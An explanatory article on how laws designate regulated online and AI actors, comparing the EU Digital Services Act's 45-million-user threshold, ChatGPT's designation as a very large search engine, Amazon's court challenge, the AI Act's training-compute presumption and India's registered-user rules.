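# Designating regulated AI actors by user reach or by model capability

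## What it means to designate a regulated actor

Designation is the legal act or automatic rule that places a service, an AI model or a company in a tier with extra duties. Technology laws often put light duties on a whole industry and heavier ones on a few members, so they need a way to identify those few. For online services, the European Union and India count users. For AI models, the EU looks mainly at the model itself, above all at how much computation went into training it.

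These methods can single out very different products. In August 2026 the European Commission placed ChatGPT, which had 159.1 million monthly users in the EU, in the top tier of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. In April of that year, another AI company, Anthropic, had released Claude Mythos Preview, a model with an exceptional ability to break into computer systems, only to selected organisations. A rule based on user numbers would impose extra duties on ChatGPT but not on Mythos. If the rule were based on hacking ability instead, it would cover Mythos however few people used it, but would exempt a popular chatbot built on a weaker model.

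### How a designation comes about

The Digital Services Act (DSA), for example, sets basic duties for every intermediary service, meaning any company that carries or stores other people's content online. Companies that host content have further duties, and online platforms and marketplaces have still more. Additional duties apply only to "very large online platforms" and "very large online search engines". Under the text that the Council of the EU (2022) adopted, their providers must assess the risks of their services at least once a year and take measures against the risks they find. The EU's AI Act has a similar structure. Every provider of a general-purpose model must have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the model's training content, and a smaller group has heavier duties.

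The trigger is the fact that moves a service into the higher tier. In the DSA, it is the average number of people in the EU who use the service each month. The threshold is the number at which the trigger takes effect, which the DSA sets at 45 million, or a tenth of the EU's population. If that population changes by 5% from its 2020 level, or roughly 22 million people, the Commission has to adjust the threshold. In *The application of Article 33 of Regulation (EU) 2022/2065* (2025), the European Commission put the growth so far at 2.7 million and left the threshold unchanged.

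The user threshold applies only to services that legally count as online platforms or online search engines. A web shop that sells only its own goods could therefore have 100 million customers without entering the top tier. According to the same Commission report, an AI system that fits either definition joins that tier once it reaches the usual 45 million users.

The law also has to settle who counts as a user. The DSA counts "active recipients", which includes people who look at or listen to something on a platform without ever opening an account. India counts registered users. The choice matters for a platform such as LinkedIn, which the European Commission lists with 45.2 million logged-in users a month and 132.5 million visits by people who had not logged in. On logged-in users alone, LinkedIn would be only 200,000 people above the DSA's threshold of 45 million. Including the other visitors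 would put it more clearly above the threshold, even allowing for people who visit more than once.

Under the DSA, the provider counts a service's users and publishes the figure every six months, and the Commission decides whether to designate the service. The Commission can ask for more data or rely on other information, in which case the provider usually has ten working days to respond. The Commission can also designate a service whose provider publishes no figure. The extra duties start four months after the Commission notifies the provider. A service loses its designation only after an uninterrupted year below the threshold.

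The AI Act also relies on the company to start the process. According to *Article 52* in the European Commission's edition of the Act, a provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the condition for the top tier, or of learning that the model will meet it. A developer knows the size of a training run before anyone outside the company has used the model, so a compute threshold can bring the model to the regulator's attention before release. Advance notice would make little sense for a count of actual users, which can't begin until the model is in use and which the DSA averages over six months.

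### A service, a model or a firm

A service is a product that people use, such as ChatGPT or Google Maps, and a model is a trained program that runs inside it. Developers can put one model into many services or rent it out to other companies, and they can replace the model inside a service while its name and users stay the same. If a law designates the service, the duties therefore stay with that product even when its model changes, whereas if it designates the model, the duties apply to the model in every product that offers it.

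The models at issue here are general-purpose models, which the AI Act defines as models that can competently perform a wide range of tasks and that developers can build into many other products. Some have open weights, meaning that the developer publishes the numbers the model learned in training, and anyone can download them and run a copy. Nobody then has a complete count of the users, and there may be no central service to designate, but a regulator can still designate the model.

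The third possible unit is the whole firm, including everything it makes. All three units can apply to one company, such as Google. The Commission's list has five entries for Google, each with its own user count: YouTube (416.6 million), Search (364 million), Play (284.6 million), Maps (275.6 million) and Shopping (70.8 million). Google also develops Gemini, which the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing on the law's timetable, gives as an example of a general-purpose model. In 2023 the Commission designated Google's parent company, Alphabet, as a "gatekeeper" under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's law on competition in digital markets.

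Whether a rule designates services or whole firms can settle whether a product is covered before anyone debates the user threshold. The DSA counts each service separately, so a new Google product with five million users would stay out of the top tier despite Google's size. A rule that designated firms could cover that product from its first day, but it could also cover many Google products that raise no concern.

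### Automatic, presumed or decided

Laws also differ in how a company that crosses a threshold becomes subject to the duties. In India this happens automatically, and no official has to name the company. GALA, an alliance of advertising lawyers, explains that India's 2021 rules for online intermediaries define a "significant social media intermediary" as one with more users than a threshold that the central government sets. The Tribune, an Indian newspaper, quotes the government's notice, which set the threshold at 50 lakh (5 million) registered users in India. A company above that threshold must work out for itself that it now needs, among other things, a chief compliance officer who lives in India.

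The AI Act's top tier is for general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities", meaning abilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. Because this is hard to establish case by case, *Article 51* in the European Commission's edition of the Act presumes that a model has these capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps on real numbers.

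The provider can contest the presumption by arguing, along with its notification, that its model exceptionally poses no systemic risk even though it meets the condition. The provider bears the burden of proof. If its arguments fall short, the Commission rejects them and the model stays in the tier.

The AI Act also has a third form, designation by an official's decision. The Commission may place a model in the top tier, whatever its training compute, if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. It can do so on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of scientific experts. *Annex XIII* of the Act, as reproduced by the compliance firm Prighter, lists the criteria the Commission must consider, beginning with the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the model), the quality or size of the training data, the amount of compute, and the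 kinds of input and output. A provider that disagrees can ask for a reassessment after six months, if it has new reasons.

The DSA formally belongs in this last group, since a service enters the top tier only when the Commission adopts a decision, but in practice it works more like India's rule. The Commission must designate any platform or search engine that reaches the user threshold and cannot designate one that falls short. It can still judge whether the provider counted its users properly and whether the service is a platform or search engine at all.

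The table lists the main regimes that designate actors by their number of users or by properties of the model. The AI Act entries follow the consolidated text of 27 July 2026.

| Regime | Trigger | Number | Designated unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Digital Services Act, very large online platform | Average monthly active recipients in the EU | 45 million or more | Service |
| EU Digital Services Act, very large online search engine | Average monthly active recipients in the EU | 45 million or more | Service |
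| India's 2021 intermediary rules, significant social media intermediary | Registered users in India | More than 5 million | Service |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk by presumption | Training compute | More than 10^25 FLOP | Model |
| EU AI Act, systemic risk by Commission decision | Equivalent capabilities or impact | No single number | Model |

### Why the law needs a proxy

None of these triggers is itself a harm. *Article 3* in the European Commission's edition of the AI Act defines risk as the probability of a harm combined with its severity, and nobody can determine either in advance just by inspecting a product. The DSA suggests that a serious attempt to assess them would consider how many people a failure could affect, whether the damage is reversible, and how hard it would be to put right. That work is slow, and the law requires it of a service *after* designation. If a legislator required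 it of every company to find out which companies should do it, tiers would be unnecessary. So the law uses a proxy, something easy to measure that tends to go along with the danger.

Both EU laws use the term "systemic risk" for the danger they address, but it covers different things in each. In the DSA, it means society-wide harm from a very large service: the spread of illegal content, or damage to fundamental rights, elections, public security, public health, children or people's well-being. In the AI Act, it means a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models, one that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread through the products built on them. A user count suits the DSA's list fairly well, since many of those harms grow with the number of people exposed. Training compute is plausibly linked to capability, but the AI Act's definition also mentions the *reach*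 of models as a source of their impact, and training compute gives no information about reach.

Any proxy for risk produces both false positives, which are low-risk services or models that get the extra duties, and false negatives, which are high-risk ones that don't. Suppose a hypothetical market has 1,000 services, 20 of them dangerous. If 25 services have more than 45 million users, and 15 of those are dangerous, a threshold of 45 million users produces ten false positives and five false negatives. Lowering the threshold to cover 80 services, 18 of them dangerous, reduces the false negatives to two but raises the false positives to 62. Since moving the threshold reduces one kind of error while increasing the other, the legislator needs a better proxy, or a second one, to reduce both.

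Real cases are harder to classify. If the worry is hacking, Mythos is a clear false negative for a user count, because it has only a few selected users. Wikipedia is a less clear case. Its 151.1 million monthly users in the EU make it a very large online platform, in the same tier as TikTok and X. Someone worried about addictive design or counterfeit goods could fairly call that a false positive, though someone worried about what voters read before an election might not.

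The AI Act and the DSA handle false positives and false negatives differently. Under the AI Act, a provider can contest the presumption, which allows false positives to be corrected, and the Commission can designate further models, which allows it to correct false negatives. Under the DSA, a platform above the threshold of 45 million users cannot avoid designation by showing that it is harmless, and the Commission cannot designate a dangerous platform below it. This makes designation faster and more predictable. In its 2025 report, the European Commission judged the threshold well calibrated, noting that it had designated more services than it once expected and that they ranged from social media to app stores and pornography sites. That is decent evidence that the rule finds large services of many kinds, but it provides little evidence about false negatives, because counting those would require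 examining the harm done by services below the threshold.

A fixed threshold can also become outdated, because a number chosen for one generation of models can be too low for the next. The AI Act's top tier is for the most advanced models, and the European Commission accepts in its questions and answers on the Act that the models in this group may change as the technology advances. The Commission therefore has the power to amend the threshold.

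Another disadvantage of a sharp threshold is that companies can plan around it. Roblox, a gaming platform, reports 46.6 million monthly users in the EU and has the full set of duties. An identical platform with 44.6 million would have none of the extra duties. Suppose, again with invented figures, that the extra duties cost a company €10 million a year and that each additional user is worth €5 a year. Crossing the threshold then pays only if the company expects to end up more than two million users above it. A company that expects to reach 100 million users would still gain by crossing, but one that expects to level off at 46 million would do better to stop at 44.9 million, or to find a way of counting that gives 44.9 million.

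The temptation to stay under a regulatory threshold comes earlier and is easier to act on when the threshold is based on compute rather than users. A developer decides how large a training run will be before it starts and can plan to finish just under the limit, while a platform would have to turn people away to stay under a user limit.

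## Counting a service's users: the EU's very large platforms and search engines

The DSA sets its threshold at 45 million "average monthly active recipients" of a service in the EU. Each part of that phrase affects the total, and therefore how easily a provider can stay under the threshold.

### Who counts as active

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Services Act* (2022) defines a recipient as any person or organisation that uses an intermediary service. A platform's recipients are active if they have asked it to host something, or have seen or heard something it hosts. A trader who lists a lamp on a marketplace is active, and so is a visitor who looks at the lamp without buying it.

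The test for search engines is narrower. An active recipient must have entered a query and then seen information that the engine has indexed. The owners of the indexed websites don't count. This matters for ChatGPT because people can use it every day without triggering a web search.

Under recital 77 of the Act's explanatory preamble, providers should count people rather than visits. For example, Amazon's online store has at least eight national websites in the EU, and a customer who uses both the French and German sites should count once, where possible. Providers can leave out bots if they can do so without extra tracking. They should also leave out people who only come across a platform's content indirectly, such as through a search engine's links.

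However, the Act doesn't require providers to track individuals, and without tracking they often can't tell whether a phone and a laptop belong to the same person. The published figure is therefore an estimate. An error of a few per cent wouldn't matter for most designated services, but it could for Roblox, which is close to the threshold. If 4% of its 46.6 million users were duplicates, the true number would be 44.7 million, below the threshold. ChatGPT would drop below the threshold only if about 72% of its 159.1 million users were duplicates. The Act allows the Commission to set a binding method of counting, and the Commission published guidance on counting in 2023, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons in *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU*.

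### Crossing the threshold and dropping back

Providers average their monthly counts over six months. A new service with 30, 35, 40, 48, 55 and 62 million active recipients in successive months averages 45 million, which is enough for designation, even though it had fewer than that in three of the six months. A service with 40 million in five months and 60 million in the sixth averages 43.3 million, which is too low for designation.

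Averaging keeps one unusually popular month from triggering designation by itself, but it also delays the designation of a service that is growing quickly. The Commission or the national regulator can therefore ask for a fresh figure between the half-yearly publications. Recital 78 mentions high turnover or market value as a sign that a service could grow fast, so a company's wealth can be a reason to check its user numbers more often, but it does not change the threshold.

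Recital 76 justifies the threshold on the grounds that once a service reaches a significant share of the EU's population, its risks "may have a disproportionate impact". The legislators set that share at a tenth of the population, or 45 million people, and called this an "operational threshold". The recital doesn't describe any particular change in a platform as it passes that number.

Leaving the tier takes longer than entering it. One six-month average at or above 45 million users is enough for designation, but a service must spend a year below that threshold to leave. Its extra duties then continue for another four months after the Commission notifies the provider, so they last at least 16 months after the service falls below the threshold. This prevents a service that hovers around 45 million from moving in and out of the tier every half-year.

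The Commission designated Stripchat, a pornographic live-streaming site, in December 2023 and withdrew the designation in May 2025, after the site's user count had stayed below 45 million for a year. Stripchat still has the ordinary duties of an online platform, such as protecting minors who can access it.

### What the extra duties are for

The main duties, and the harm or weakness that each addresses, are as follows.

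| Duty | What the provider must do | What it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Assess the service's risks every year, and before launching a feature that could critically affect them | Illegal content; damage to fundamental rights; threats to elections and public security; harm to health, minors and well-being |
| Mitigation | Change the design, moderation, terms or advertising, for example by adding age checks or labelling deepfakes | The risks found in the assessment |
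| Crisis response | Take measures that the Commission requires, for up to three months at first | Serious threats to public security or public health |
| Independent audit | Pay for an outside audit every year | Companies' interest in judging themselves kindly |
| Recommendations without profiling | Offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use a profile of the user | Loss of privacy, and discrimination through personalised ranking |
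| Advertising archive | Publish each advertisement, who paid for it and whom it targeted, until a year after it last ran | Illegal advertisements, manipulation and disinformation |
| Data access | Give data to regulators and approved researchers | Harms that outsiders can't otherwise detect |
| Compliance staff | Keep an independent compliance team whose head reports directly to top management | Commercial pressure on decisions about risk |

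Providers must also publish transparency reports and pay the Commission a supervisory fee. Fines can reach 6% of worldwide annual turnover, as the law firm Burges Salmon notes in *When a Chatbot Becomes a Search Engine*.

Most of these duties require a company to find out what harm its service does and to let other people check its findings, and few prohibit anything. This makes sense if the legislators knew that a service was large but not whether it was dangerous. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026), an article on a website about constitutional law, cites estimates of what this work costs a single large platform. They range from $150 million, from the research arm of an industry association, to €260 million a year, from the Bertelsmann foundation. Such costs give a company good reason to care whether the law classes its product as a platform or search engine at all.

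### How a chatbot became a search engine

In October 2025 OpenAI disclosed that ChatGPT's search feature had an average of 120.4 million monthly users in the EU, 2.7 times the threshold. The audience was clearly large enough, but the Commission spent the following months considering whether a chatbot could be a search engine. By the time it designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine on 31 August 2026, the figure had grown to 159.1 million.

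The Act defines an online search engine as an intermediary service that lets people enter queries on any subject to search, in principle, all websites, and that returns results "in any format". ChatGPT easily fits most of this definition. A prompt is a query, the chatbot can search the web, and prose is a format. Pinsent Masons reports that the Commission called ChatGPT a "hybrid service" because it can both hold a conversation and search the web, and that the Commission treats it as a search engine because of the web search.

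OpenAI had partly accepted this. Its transparency reports had treated ChatGPT as subject to the ordinary duties of search engines since 2024, as Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) point out in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*. The two had argued for such a designation in 2023, when ChatGPT was about to get access to the web.

The harder part of the definition is the word "intermediary". The Act recognises three kinds of intermediary service: those that transmit other people's information, those that store it temporarily to speed up transmission, and those that host it at a user's request. ChatGPT doesn't obviously do any of these when it writes an answer, because the answer comes from the model and not from a user. A Verfassungsblog post argues that the chatbot is a host because it stores what its users type and uses it to improve later results. *Between search and platform*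 (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) makes a similar argument and adds the example of "custom GPTs", versions of the chatbot that users set up for a particular purpose and OpenAI stores for them.

The objection has some force, but it would also exclude Google, which doesn't index the web at its users' request either and which the legislators plainly meant to cover. Lorente and Gardhouse therefore argue that search engines in general count as hosts, though the Act leaves this unclear. If they are right, ChatGPT's search function is no more unusual a case than Google's.

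The Commission had also shown it was willing to judge a company by what it does rather than how it describes itself. In December 2025, when it fined the social network X €120 million under the DSA, it took a "functional approach" to deciding who provides a service. But as of February 2026, according to Verfassungsblog, no court had decided how the definition of a search engine applies to generative AI, so the Commission's reading could still fail if challenged.

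The extra duties apply to ChatGPT from January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*. MLex's *ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox receive designations under EU’s DSA* (2026), a news summary from the same day, gave the deadline as the end of November. The Commission's date matches the Act's four-month period, which runs from 31 August to the end of December.

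Several of the duties will work differently for a chatbot than for a social network. OpenAI must assess its risks before making any change that could critically affect them, and the law firm Slaughter and May expects this to be more demanding for AI services because their models and features change often. OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT in 31 European countries shortly before the designation, so it will need a public archive of them. Researchers will be able to request data on which sources ChatGPT cites. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch is already using the same right to study whether Google's AI-written summaries draw readers away from news sites.

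ChatGPT was the first generative AI service in the top tier, which had 28 members after the designations of 31 August. Some generative AI features were already in the tier as part of a designated service, such as the AI-written summaries in Google Search. The Commission's reasoning also applies to any other chatbot that searches the web and has at least 45 million search users in the EU. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president, said it would "not hesitate" to designate further platforms that met the threshold.

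A service still has to be a platform or a search engine to be designated. A chatbot that never searched the web wouldn't meet the definition of a search engine, and it wouldn't be a platform unless it also published users' content. It could have 200 million users in the EU and still stay out of the tier. Slaughter and May therefore went a little too far in concluding from the new designations that reach and risk now matter more than the type of service.

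### Conversations that do not search the web

The Commission's announcement names ChatGPT as a whole, but the 159.1 million are users of its search function. They are only "a slice" of ChatGPT's EU users, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine, and in many conversations the model answers from what it learned in training without searching. It is unclear whether OpenAI must also assess and reduce the risks of those conversations.

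Suppose a lonely teenager talks to ChatGPT for hours every evening and the chatbot never searches the web. OpenAI has to assess the risks of harm to minors and to mental well-being, but it could leave these conversations out of its assessment if the designation covers only search.

The argument for including them starts from Article 34, which requires a provider to assess risks from its service "and its related systems, including algorithmic systems". Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function is arguably such a system. They add that even if it isn't, OpenAI would have to examine how it trains its model and how ChatGPT ranks and cites sources, because these also affect the search answers. If the same model writes both kinds of answer, a change that makes it safer in search will often make it safer in ordinary conversation too.

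There are also good arguments for the narrower reading. The Act doesn't apply to a service that isn't an intermediary service, even when people reach it through one. Someone who gets an answer from the model's training alone has seen no indexed information, so they aren't an active recipient of a search engine. The Commission set a precedent of sorts when it designated Snapchat for its social network and not for its private messaging. If everything offered alongside web search counted as a related system, a company that added web search to a large product could bring the whole product under the DSA's top tier, including parts that have little to do with finding information.

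The broader reading seems more convincing where search and conversation mix. A user may ask about a medicine, get an answer based on a web search, and then discuss it with ChatGPT for an hour without another search. It would be artificial for OpenAI to assess only the first reply. The case is weaker for someone who only uses ChatGPT to correct the grammar of letters. The Commission may settle how much of ChatGPT the extra duties cover through its supervision, but it can't enforce them until January 2027.

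Another route would be to designate part of ChatGPT as a platform. Lorente and Gardhouse argue that ChatGPT's duties should cover its platform-like features as well as its search function. Custom GPTs are the obvious candidate, because users create them and can share them with the public. But a separate platform would need 45 million active recipients of its own, and the designation would still not cover ordinary private conversations.

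### Amazon's challenge to the user threshold

The DSA treats 45 million users as enough to justify extra duties for any kind of platform. Amazon challenged this before the EU General Court in *Amazon EU Sàrl v European Commission* (2025). It had reported on 17 February 2023 that its store had more than 45 million monthly users in the EU, and the Commission designated the store 67 days later, on 25 April. Amazon didn't dispute that it met the conditions, unlike the fashion retailer Zalando, which contested its count in a separate case. Amazon argued that the threshold was unlawful because it imposed the duties on marketplaces.

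Amazon relied mainly on the freedom to conduct a business, which the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects. It said the duties were a heavy burden and were meant to reduce risks that marketplaces don't cause. In a statement printed in *EU court dismisses Amazon's request to scrap EU tech label*, by the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, the company said the top tier was designed for very large companies that distribute speech and information and get their revenue mainly from advertising, whereas its store "only sells goods".

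Amazon also relied on the word "systemic", which the EU took from financial regulation. A bank's failure is a systemic risk because banks lend to one another, so one collapse can cause others. Marketplaces aren't connected in this way, and if one sells counterfeit chargers, its competitors don't fail. Amazon concluded that marketplaces can't create systemic risks.

The General Court dismissed the whole case on 19 November 2025. *Amazon, systemic risk, and the Digital Services Act* (Stanescu, 2026) explains that the court rejected the argument about banks because, under the DSA, a risk is systemic if it threatens society as a whole and could affect a significant part of the EU's population, whether or not marketplaces depend on one another. The court agreed with Amazon that the duties interfere with its freedom to do business, since they can be costly and technically difficult. But it found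 the interference justified because a marketplace of that size can infringe consumers' rights and spread illegal content, which under the DSA includes dangerous and counterfeit products.

The court found that the threshold's distinction based on user numbers was neither arbitrary nor "manifestly inappropriate", according to the press release by the Court of Justice of the European Union, *Judgment of the General Court in Case T-367/23* (2025). It reasoned that a platform with more than 45 million users can expose many people to illegal content.

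That is a lenient test. EU legislators have broad discretion over political, economic and social choices, and the court asked only whether they had made an obvious mistake. It didn't have to decide whether Amazon's store is dangerous, whether 45 million is the best threshold, or whether another measure would predict harm better than user numbers. So although the judgment is strong authority that the EU may legally use size as a proxy, it is weak evidence that size is a good proxy.

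The court's reasoning also leaves a difficulty, because a large marketplace may be no more dangerous for each shopper than a small one. Suppose one shopper in 1,000 receives a dangerous product, whichever marketplace they use. A marketplace with 50 million shoppers then exposes 50,000 people, but so do 50 marketplaces with a million shoppers each, taken together. In that case the argument for singling out the large marketplace is practical, because one audit covers as many people as 50 audits of its small competitors would. Recital 76 of the DSA makes a stronger claim, that very large platforms can cause risks "different in scope and impact" from those of smaller ones. This is plausible for a social network on which a false story can reach most voters before anyone corrects it, but less obvious for a marketplace.

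Hosuk Lee-Makiyama, who directs the European Centre for International Political Economy, a think tank, criticised the ruling on similar grounds. He told Courthouse News, a legal news service, that the EU was putting convenience ahead of "a genuine risk assessment". He noted that the court itself had said case-by-case reviews would take longer, cost more and create legal uncertainty. Those drawbacks are real, and they are the usual reason for having a fixed threshold. His other complaint, that the rule leaves dominant national companies untouched, is harder to answer. A marketplace used by every resident of Sweden, Portugal and Greece would have just over 30 million users, well short of the top tier, however much those three countries depended on it.

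Lawyers disagree about how far the judgment reaches. The DSA Observatory's *What makes a risk "systemic"?*, an early commentary, treats it as the first substantial, though partial, explanation of systemic risk. According to Stanescu, the Observatory sees the judgment as a break with financial regulation, which he thinks is an overstatement. He thinks the court rejected only the idea that systemic risk requires connected firms. The DSA still resembles banking supervision because it places preventive duties on a few large companies and leaves legislators wide discretion about how to do so.

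They also differ on whether the DSA's list of systemic risks is complete. The Observatory infers from the judgment that it is, whereas Stanescu thinks the court didn't decide the question. This could matter for ChatGPT, because if the list is complete, OpenAI doesn't have to assess a risk that fits none of its categories, however many people use the chatbot.

Amazon and the Commission have both appealed. *Amazon appeals EU court ruling upholding most stringent digital law obligations* (Tar, 2026) reported Amazon's appeal in February 2026. The Commission won the case but objects to how the court let Amazon argue it, according to MLex's *Amazon ruling over Digital Services Act obligations challenged by EU Commission* (2026). Before the General Court, the Commission had argued that Amazon was really attacking the duties in Articles 34 to 43, which were not the legal basis of its designation.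 The judges disagreed, because the article that sets the threshold also makes those duties apply. If the Court of Justice sides with the Commission, companies will find it harder to attack those duties by challenging their designation.

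## Registered users and official discretion: India's significant intermediaries and similar rules

India counts accounts, whereas the EU counts active people. India also sets a much lower threshold and lets the government extend the extra duties to services below it. The main text is the *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Rules, 2021* (2021), which the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) issued under the Information Technology Act of 2000.

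### Which services can enter the higher tier

The Act defines an intermediary as anyone who receives, stores or transmits an electronic record on behalf of another person, or who provides any service with respect to that record. Its examples include telecoms companies, web hosts, online marketplaces and cyber cafes. It also names search engines, whose classification lawyers in the EU still dispute.

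Only a "social media intermediary", a service that "primarily or solely" enables online interaction between users, can be placed in the higher, "significant" tier. MeitY's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* (2021), a guide without legal force, lists some typical features of social media, such as a "follow" button, contact with strangers and tools that help posts go viral. Services that mainly offer commerce, internet access, search, email or storage typically don't qualify.

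Amazon's store would therefore normally stay out of the Indian tier, no matter how many customers it had. ChatGPT would too if India treated it as a search engine, as the EU did when it put ChatGPT in its top tier.

The government set the five-million threshold in a separate notification the day after it issued the rules, and it can change the figure with another notification.

India's threshold of five million users is only about 0.4% of its population, which the Internet Society (2021), a non-profit organisation that promotes an open internet, put at 1.3 billion. The EU's threshold is a tenth of its population, a share 26 times as large. A tenth of India's population would be 130 million people. According to user numbers in Money9's *Government sets 50 lakh users threshold to define significant social media intermediary*, a news report from February 2021, WhatsApp (530 million), YouTube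 (448 million), Facebook (410 million) and Instagram (210 million) would all have passed that higher threshold. Twitter, with 17.5 million, would have fallen far short.

The Internet Society concluded that most platforms qualify as significant. That is probably true of well-known platforms, but doubtful for the many small forums and apps that never reach five million accounts.

### The extra duties

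A significant intermediary must appoint a chief compliance officer, a contact whom the police can reach at any hour, and an officer who handles users' complaints, all of whom must live in India. The compliance officer can be personally liable in proceedings over users' content if the company neglects its duties. The Centre for Internet and Society, an Indian research organisation, warned that companies afraid of an employee's arrest would be more likely to obey excessive orders to remove content or hand over data.

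The company must also publish a monthly report on the complaints it received, what it did about them, and how many links its automated tools removed. The Centre welcomed the transparency but thought monthly reporting was too frequent, noting that Germany's law on online hate speech required reports only every six months.

Significant intermediaries must also "endeavour" to use automated tools to find depictions of rape and child sexual abuse, as well as exact copies of material they have already removed on official orders. People must oversee the tools and review them for accuracy and bias. A 2018 draft would have required every intermediary to filter all unlawful material.

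The duty to trace messages applies to services that mainly provide messaging, such as WhatsApp. A court or an authorised official can order the company to identify the first person in India who sent a particular message. The order must concern a serious offence, such as one against national security or public order, or one involving rape or child sexual abuse. It is allowed only if no less intrusive method would work.

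Many messaging services use end-to-end encryption, which prevents even the company from reading the messages. MeitY suggests that these services could use a hash, a short code that a program computes from the message before encryption. Identical messages have identical hashes, so the company could use the hash of a message the police already have to look up who first sent it. The Centre for Internet and Society objects that anyone holding the stored hashes could compute the hashes of common phrases and look for matches, which would reveal the contents of many private messages. It adds that the company couldn't check whether a phone had sent the correct hash, so a determined criminal could evade the system.

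Tying this duty to size also creates a loophole, because a criminal who fears tracing can move to a messaging service with fewer than five million accounts.

### Losing legal immunity

Section 79 of the Act protects intermediaries from liability for what their users post, if they meet certain conditions. Under Rule 7, an intermediary that fails to observe the rules loses this protection and can be punished under any applicable law. The EU, by contrast, can fine a company for breaking the DSA.

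Suppose a user posts a defamatory video on a large social network that never appointed a compliance officer. If the victim sued, the network could not rely on its usual immunity and would have to defend itself under defamation law, though it might still win. The cost of breaking the rules therefore depends heavily on what users post, and a minor lapse could be expensive.

Smaller intermediaries can also lose their immunity if they fail to meet the basic duties in Rule 3. A company that crosses the threshold must meet more conditions to keep its immunity.

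### Accounts or active users

MeitY's guide defines registered users as those who have created an account. Suppose Service A has 6 million accounts in India but only 1 million active users, while Service B has 4 million accounts, all of them active. India's rule places only A in the higher tier. If one active user in 1,000 sees a harmful video each month, A exposes 1,000 people and B exposes 4,000, so the extra duties apply to the service that does less harm. A threshold of 3 million active users would cover only B, and one of 5 million would cover neither.

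Registered accounts are easy to count because a company can take the number from its own database without deciding what qualifies as activity. But one person can hold several accounts, and abandoned accounts stay in the total until someone closes them. The count also misses people who use video sites or chatbots without signing in.

The rules set no averaging period for counting users, no schedule for publishing the figures and no procedure for leaving the tier. On 26 May 2021, the day the extra duties took effect, MeitY sent significant intermediaries a letter, *Requesting details of compliance* (2021), that asked for answers "preferably today itself". It asked companies to name their services in the tier and the officers they had appointed. Any company that believed it was outside the tier had to explain why and give the number of registered users for each of its services.

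Rule 4(9) lets the ministry demand further information only from significant intermediaries, so it doesn't clearly help against a company that wrongly denies being one.

### Extending the duties to smaller services

Rule 6 lets MeitY impose any or all of the extra duties on an intermediary that isn't a significant social media intermediary. The ministry can do this only if the service lets people publish or transmit information in a way that may create a "material risk of harm" to India's sovereignty and integrity, the security of the state, friendly relations with other countries, or public order. It must give its reasons in writing.

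When assessing the risk, the ministry must consider whether users can interact, even if that isn't the service's main purpose, and whether they can reach enough people for information to spread widely. An order can cover just one part of a website or app. For example, the ministry could apply the duties to the public comments on a shopping site but not to the shop itself.

The case for this power is that a small service can do serious damage before it reaches five million accounts. MeitY's guide says the rules were partly a response to false and hateful messages that had led to riots and lynchings. If such messages spread through a local app with 800,000 users, a fixed threshold would leave the app out of the higher tier, but Rule 6 lets the ministry act at once. The ministry can also impose only the duties that suit the problem, such as requiring a police contact but not monthly reports.

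The Centre for Internet and Society recommends deleting Rule 6. It argues that the grounds are too broad and that the government could use the rule to raise costs for small services that carry dissenting speech. It also points out that internet providers and network operators are intermediaries but couldn't technically carry out many of the duties.

The technical objection is the weaker one, because the ministry can leave out duties that make no sense, and a network cable does not really offer "interaction between users". The worry about dissent is more serious because the same ministry identifies the risk, chooses the duties and issues the order, and Rule 6 provides for no hearing, expiry date or periodic review. A company could still go to court, but a small one might not be able to afford it. Written reasons would give a judge something to examine, though "public order" gives the ministry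 a lot of discretion.

Rule 6 also poorly matches some of the harms the rules are meant to address. MeitY's guide emphasises the safety of women and children, but Rule 6 mentions neither. An app that encouraged self-harm among 300,000 teenagers might be very dangerous without threatening public order or the security of the state.

### The 2026 rules on synthetic media

In February 2026 the government amended the rules to deal with deepfakes and other "synthetically generated information". The term covers audio, images or video created or altered by computer so that they look or sound real, and that people are likely to mistake for a real person or event. It does not cover a chatbot's written answers.

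All intermediaries must now take reasonable technical measures against unlawful synthetic media and ensure that lawful synthetic media have labels and traceable metadata. Significant intermediaries have further duties under a new Rule 4(1A), according to Vikaspedia's *Information Technology (Intermediary Guidelines and Digital Media Ethics Code) Amendment Rules, 2026*, a guide on an Indian government portal. Before publishing a user's content, they must ask the user whether it is synthetic, check the answer with technical tools, and add a prominent label if the content is synthetic.

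Suppose someone uploads a realistic video of a politician to Instagram. Instagram has to ask about the video and check the answer before publishing it. Service B, which has 4 million active users, doesn't have to do either, although the video might reach more people there than on Service A. One reason to limit the duty to larger services is that checking every upload is expensive. On that view, the threshold is a proxy for both what a company can afford and the harm it might do.

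The amendments also shortened several deadlines, which apply to intermediaries of every size.

| Task | 2021 deadline | 2026 deadline |
|---|---|---|
| Remove unlawful content after a court order or government notice | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| Remove intimate or impersonating images after a complaint | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Resolve an ordinary complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

In practice, a three-hour deadline requires staff to be available day and night, which is much harder for a company with ten employees than for Meta. As the basic duties become heavier, the five-million threshold protects small services less.

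### Whether a chatbot is an intermediary

The government has avoided saying in general whether chatbots are intermediaries. In July 2026 a member of parliament asked whether they are, and whether the government would distinguish AI systems that help people find others' content from those that generate their own. ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026) reports that Jitin Prasada, a junior minister at MeitY, replied that the answer depends on the nature of the service, its functions and the applicable law. He announced no separate guidelines.

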